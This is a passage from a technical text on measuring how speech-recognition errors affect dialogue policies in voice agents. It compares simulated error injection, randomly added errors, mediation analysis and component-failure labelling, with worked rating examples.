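A developer can also run each policy with simulated users and corrupt their input at a chosen rate. Repeating this at, say, 0%, 15% and 30% shows how each policy's performance changes with the error rate. The result at 0% estimates the policy's performance under perfect recognition, at least with simulated users.

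The simplest error generators work on meaning. If the simulated user asks for Italian food, the generator replaces "Italian" with another cuisine in a fixed share of turns, as in the Interaction Quality simulations. Other generators drop, insert and swap words, ideally using pairs that a real recogniser has confused, such as "Torino" and "Trento". The most realistic approach turns the simulated user's words into speech, degrades the sound and feeds the result to the system. Ray and colleagues used seven synthetic voices and added street or indoor noise, a burst such as a dog bark about once a minute, telephone compression and about 2% lost audio.

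An error rate alone does not measure how harmful the errors are. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) compared two recognisers on workplace recordings full of file paths, phone numbers and similar details. Both had word error rates near 10%, but Whisper preserved 87.3% of the critical values and Parakeet 78.8%. Chiba and colleagues found that word error rate predicted an agent's success only weakly, with a correlation of 0.22. The correlation was 0.47 for a measure that checked which of a task's requirements had survived transcription and applied the task's own scoring rules to them. A simulator set to the right error rate can therefore still produce errors that are much more or less harmful than real ones.

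A more serious problem arises if the generator ignores what the system has just asked. Policy D from the live-experiment example asks closed questions, so the recogniser spoils only 10% of its conversations, against 30% of A's. D earns 3.4 stars when recognition is good and 2.0 when it is bad. A simulator that spoils 30% of conversations for both policies gives D

$$0.7 \times 3.4 + 0.3 \times 2.0 = 2.98,$$

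which is 0.14 below A's 3.12. With the real recogniser, D averages 3.26 and wins by 0.14. The simulator correctly answers which policy is better when both face the same errors. It gives the wrong answer about live ratings because it leaves out D's main advantage.

To include that advantage, developers can use human-checked transcripts to estimate a separate error rate for each kind of question. Generators that produce audio capture part of it automatically, because a long answer gives the recogniser more chances to make errors. This works only if the simulated users' answers are realistic in length.

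For MILABOT's own simulator, Serban and colleagues sorted user utterances into 60 classes, defined by ten types of utterance (such as a request or a greeting), three kinds of sentiment, and whether the utterance was generic. After each reply, neural networks predicted the class of the user's next utterance, and the simulator drew a recorded conversation from that class at random. The recordings contained real recognition errors, but a reply such as "Do you have pets?" or "What did you do today?" could affect how many errors followed only indirectly, by changing the predicted class. The reward model was trained on Mechanical Turk labels based on the transcript alone, so it had no direct way to penalise a good answer to a misheard question.

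The simulated results also matched the live ones poorly. Supervised AMT had the best simulated total reward, −6.46 against −11.33 for the hand-written baseline, but scored slightly below the baseline with real users. Serban and colleagues acknowledge that Supervised AMT had an unfair advantage in the simulator because it also supplied the reward.

Even with a realistic simulator, an experiment needs some measure of satisfaction. Simulated callers in *τ-Voice* have perfect memory and more patience than real people, so they would probably tolerate errors that make a real user hang up. A reward model could rate the simulated conversations, but if it gives replies lower scores because of recognition errors, the experiment won't separate the effects of the two.

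### Adding errors at random

Researchers can deliberately worsen recognition for real users instead of simulating them. They randomly assign each user to a policy and a level of added recognition error. They then fit a line relating each policy's average ratings to the error rate and extend it back to an error rate of zero.

In the example, the recogniser spoils 30% of conversations. To raise this to 40%, the experiment has to spoil one in seven of the conversations that would have gone well, and to reach 50%, two in seven. The averages would be:

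| Conversations with bad recognition | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (no added errors) | 3.12 | 3.22 |
| 40% | 2.96 | 3.16 |
| 50% | 2.80 | 3.10 |
| 0% (extended line) | 3.60 | 3.40 |

Policy A's rating falls by 0.16 stars for every ten percentage points of added error, and policy B's falls by 0.06. The two ratings are equal when errors spoil 20% of conversations, so A is the better choice for any recogniser that spoils fewer. Because the extra errors are assigned at random, noisy rooms and strong accents are about equally common at every error level, so the declines reflect the errors themselves rather than differences between the people who usually experience them.

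The weakness is the distance between the data and zero. With equal numbers of users at each level, the estimate for a policy under perfect recognition is

$$\hat{V}_0 = 2.33\,\bar{Y}_{30} + 0.33\,\bar{Y}_{40} - 1.67\,\bar{Y}_{50},$$

where $\bar{Y}_{30}$ is the average rating at 30% and so on. The large weights magnify chance variation in the averages. If individual ratings vary as much as they did in MILABOT's first test, an 80% chance of detecting A's lead of 0.20 stars at zero error would require about 41,000 ratings. A typed test that measured the same lead directly would need about 1,650. MILABOT's three live tests collected about 3,000 between them.

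The researchers also need to know what share of conversations the recogniser spoils before any errors are added. If it is 20% rather than 30%, the lines reach zero spoiled conversations at 3.44 and 3.34, and A's estimated lead halves. The researchers can measure this share by having people check a sample of recordings. They need a separate figure for each policy, because a policy like D starts from a lower rate than A.

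The lines may also not be straight. They are straight here because each spoiled conversation has the same effect, however many others the recogniser spoils. If researchers vary the share of misheard words instead, users may tolerate the first few mistakes and give up after several more. In *τ-Voice*, the effects of different difficulties did not simply add up. For xAI's agent, the losses from noise, accents and interruptions tested separately summed to 16 percentage points, but the loss from all three together was only 10.

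Added errors must also resemble real ones, including in their confidence scores. Without the audio, MILABOT's team could have added errors only by altering the text. If they had left the original high scores attached, the scores would not have flagged the altered transcripts, and policy B would have earned 2.0 stars in those conversations instead of 2.8. Its averages would then be 3.22, 3.08 and 2.94, and extending its line to zero errors would give 3.64, above A's 3.60. B would wrongly appear to be the better policy under perfect recognition, because the artificial errors would make it look more sensitive to recognition than it is.

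The experiment also spoils some users' conversations, lowering the ratings of those conversations by an average of 1.6 stars with A or 0.6 with B. That may be acceptable for small talk if people have agreed to take part, but not on a line that handles medical calls.

Developers who have two recognisers can assign users at random to the current one or a better one, so nobody gets worse service than before. If the better one spoils 10% of conversations, the data start much closer to zero. But the two recognisers may make different kinds of mistakes, as Whisper and Parakeet do, so a line drawn between their results could reflect the kind of mistake as well as the number. MILABOT's team could not have tried this because Amazon ran the recogniser.

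### Selecting conversations and mediation analysis

Researchers with only an ordinary live experiment might compare policies within the conversations that the recogniser transcribed well. In the earlier noisy-room example, this comparison made D look worse than it was.

Random assignment makes the whole groups of users comparable, but not subgroups defined by something measured after the policy starts to act, because the policy may have affected that measure. Serban and colleagues compared their policies within bands of conversation length. Supervised Learned Reward averaged 3.31 stars in conversations of fewer than 10 utterances and 2.19 in those of 20 to 39, and they suggest that it may fail to keep users engaged. But the policy affects which users stay for 20 utterances, so each band may contain different kinds of people under different policies. Each average also came from only 30 to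 70 ratings.

The comparison is safer if it uses only information from before the policy acts. For example, the recogniser's confidence in the user's first utterance cannot depend on the policy, which has not yet replied. Researchers can split users into high- and low-confidence groups and compare the policies within each. This shows whether the better policy differs between users who are easy to recognise and those who are difficult, though even the high-confidence group will have some recognition errors later in the dialogue.

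Mediation analysis tries to go further and divide the difference between two policies into the part that passes through recognition and the part that does not. Let $P_\pi(q)$ be how often policy $\pi$ gets recognition quality $q$, and $m_\pi(q)$ its average rating when it does. For A and D, the part that does not pass through recognition is

$$\sum_q P_A(q)\,[m_D(q) - m_A(q)] = 0.7\,(3.4 - 3.6) + 0.3\,(2.0 - 2.0) = -0.14,$$

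and the part that passes through recognition is

$$\sum_q [P_D(q) - P_A(q)]\,m_D(q) = 0.2 \times 3.4 - 0.2 \times 2.0 = 0.28.$$

They add up to D's live lead of 0.14. D's dialogue is duller, but users find it easier to answer clearly, which more than makes up for the dullness. The −0.14 assumes that D has the same recognition errors as A. With perfect recognition, D would trail by 0.20.

The calculation needs only the ratings and a measure of recognition quality, but it relies on strong assumptions because recognition errors were not randomly assigned as the policy was. It assumes that no unmeasured factor affects both errors and ratings, but a noisy room can affect both. It also assumes that the policy does not create such a factor. If policy D bores people, they may mumble and give low ratings, and the analysis would attribute too much of their dissatisfaction to the recogniser.

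In the noisy-room example, D handled dialogue exactly as well as A, so the part of its effect that bypasses recognition should be zero. But D averaged 3.47 in well-recognised conversations and A averaged 3.6, so the formula gives 0.7 × (3.47 − 3.6), or −0.09. Adjusting for measured noise would reduce this error, but an inaccurate measure of recognition quality, such as a confidence score, would add more. Randomly added errors avoid the problem of noisy rooms, which is the main reason to use them despite their drawbacks.

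### Finding the component that failed

Another approach is to examine failed conversations one by one and decide which component was responsible. Ray and colleagues did this for 91 failed calls. Forty-three came from tasks that text models could do but most voice agents could not, even with clear speech. The other 48 came from tasks that most voice agents could do with clear speech but not under realistic conditions. Two people labelled the first critical error in each call, agreeing on 84% and settling the rest by discussion.

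| First critical error | Failed with clear speech | Failed only under realistic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent misheard | 10 | 16 |
| Agent reasoned badly | 13 | 16 |
| Agent made something up | 6 | 6 |
| Agent was unresponsive or ran out of time | 5 | 5 |
| Simulated caller made a mistake | 9 | 5 |

Mishearing was the first error in 23% of the failures with clear speech and 33% of those under realistic conditions. The agent often could not get a name or email address right even after the caller spelled it, so it could not verify the caller's identity.

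These shares do not measure how many calls would have succeeded with perfect recognition, because a call that fails at the identity check ends before the agent could make a reasoning error about the refund. See and Manning found that 46% of Chirpy Cardinal's replies were faulty when the user was clear and content, and 68% when the user was unclear or unhappy. If the turns with unclear or unhappy users were no harder in other ways, about two thirds of the faulty replies in those turns would have been faulty even with clear and content users.

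*Talk2Agent* shows how a later component can hide an improvement in recognition. Chiba and colleagues used a language model to correct names and technical terms in Parakeet's transcripts. Across 50 tasks, the score achievable from only the requirements preserved in the transcripts rose from 7.7% to 23.2%, but the agent's actual score stayed at about 22.7%. The actual score could exceed 7.7% because agents sometimes infer missing details. On the 15 tasks with the most relevant files in the workspace, the same correction raised the actual score from 40.6% to 52.5%.

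Assigning blame is even harder in small talk, where no database records whether a conversation succeeded. Annotators would have to judge individual replies, but See and Manning found that users do not immediately complain about most faulty replies. A labelled error may therefore have had little to do with the final rating.

Replacing a component while keeping everything else the same is a more reliable way to measure its effect than labelling its failures. *Jarvis* describes replacing the software that tracks a caller's requests and passes them to a text model. The new software raised the number of completed *τ-Voice* tasks from 29 to 192 out of 278, while the listening model, the text model and the rule for accepting requests stayed the same. With a different listening model, the same replacement raised the number only from 29 to 38. The effect of any one component, including the recogniser,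 therefore depends on the others.
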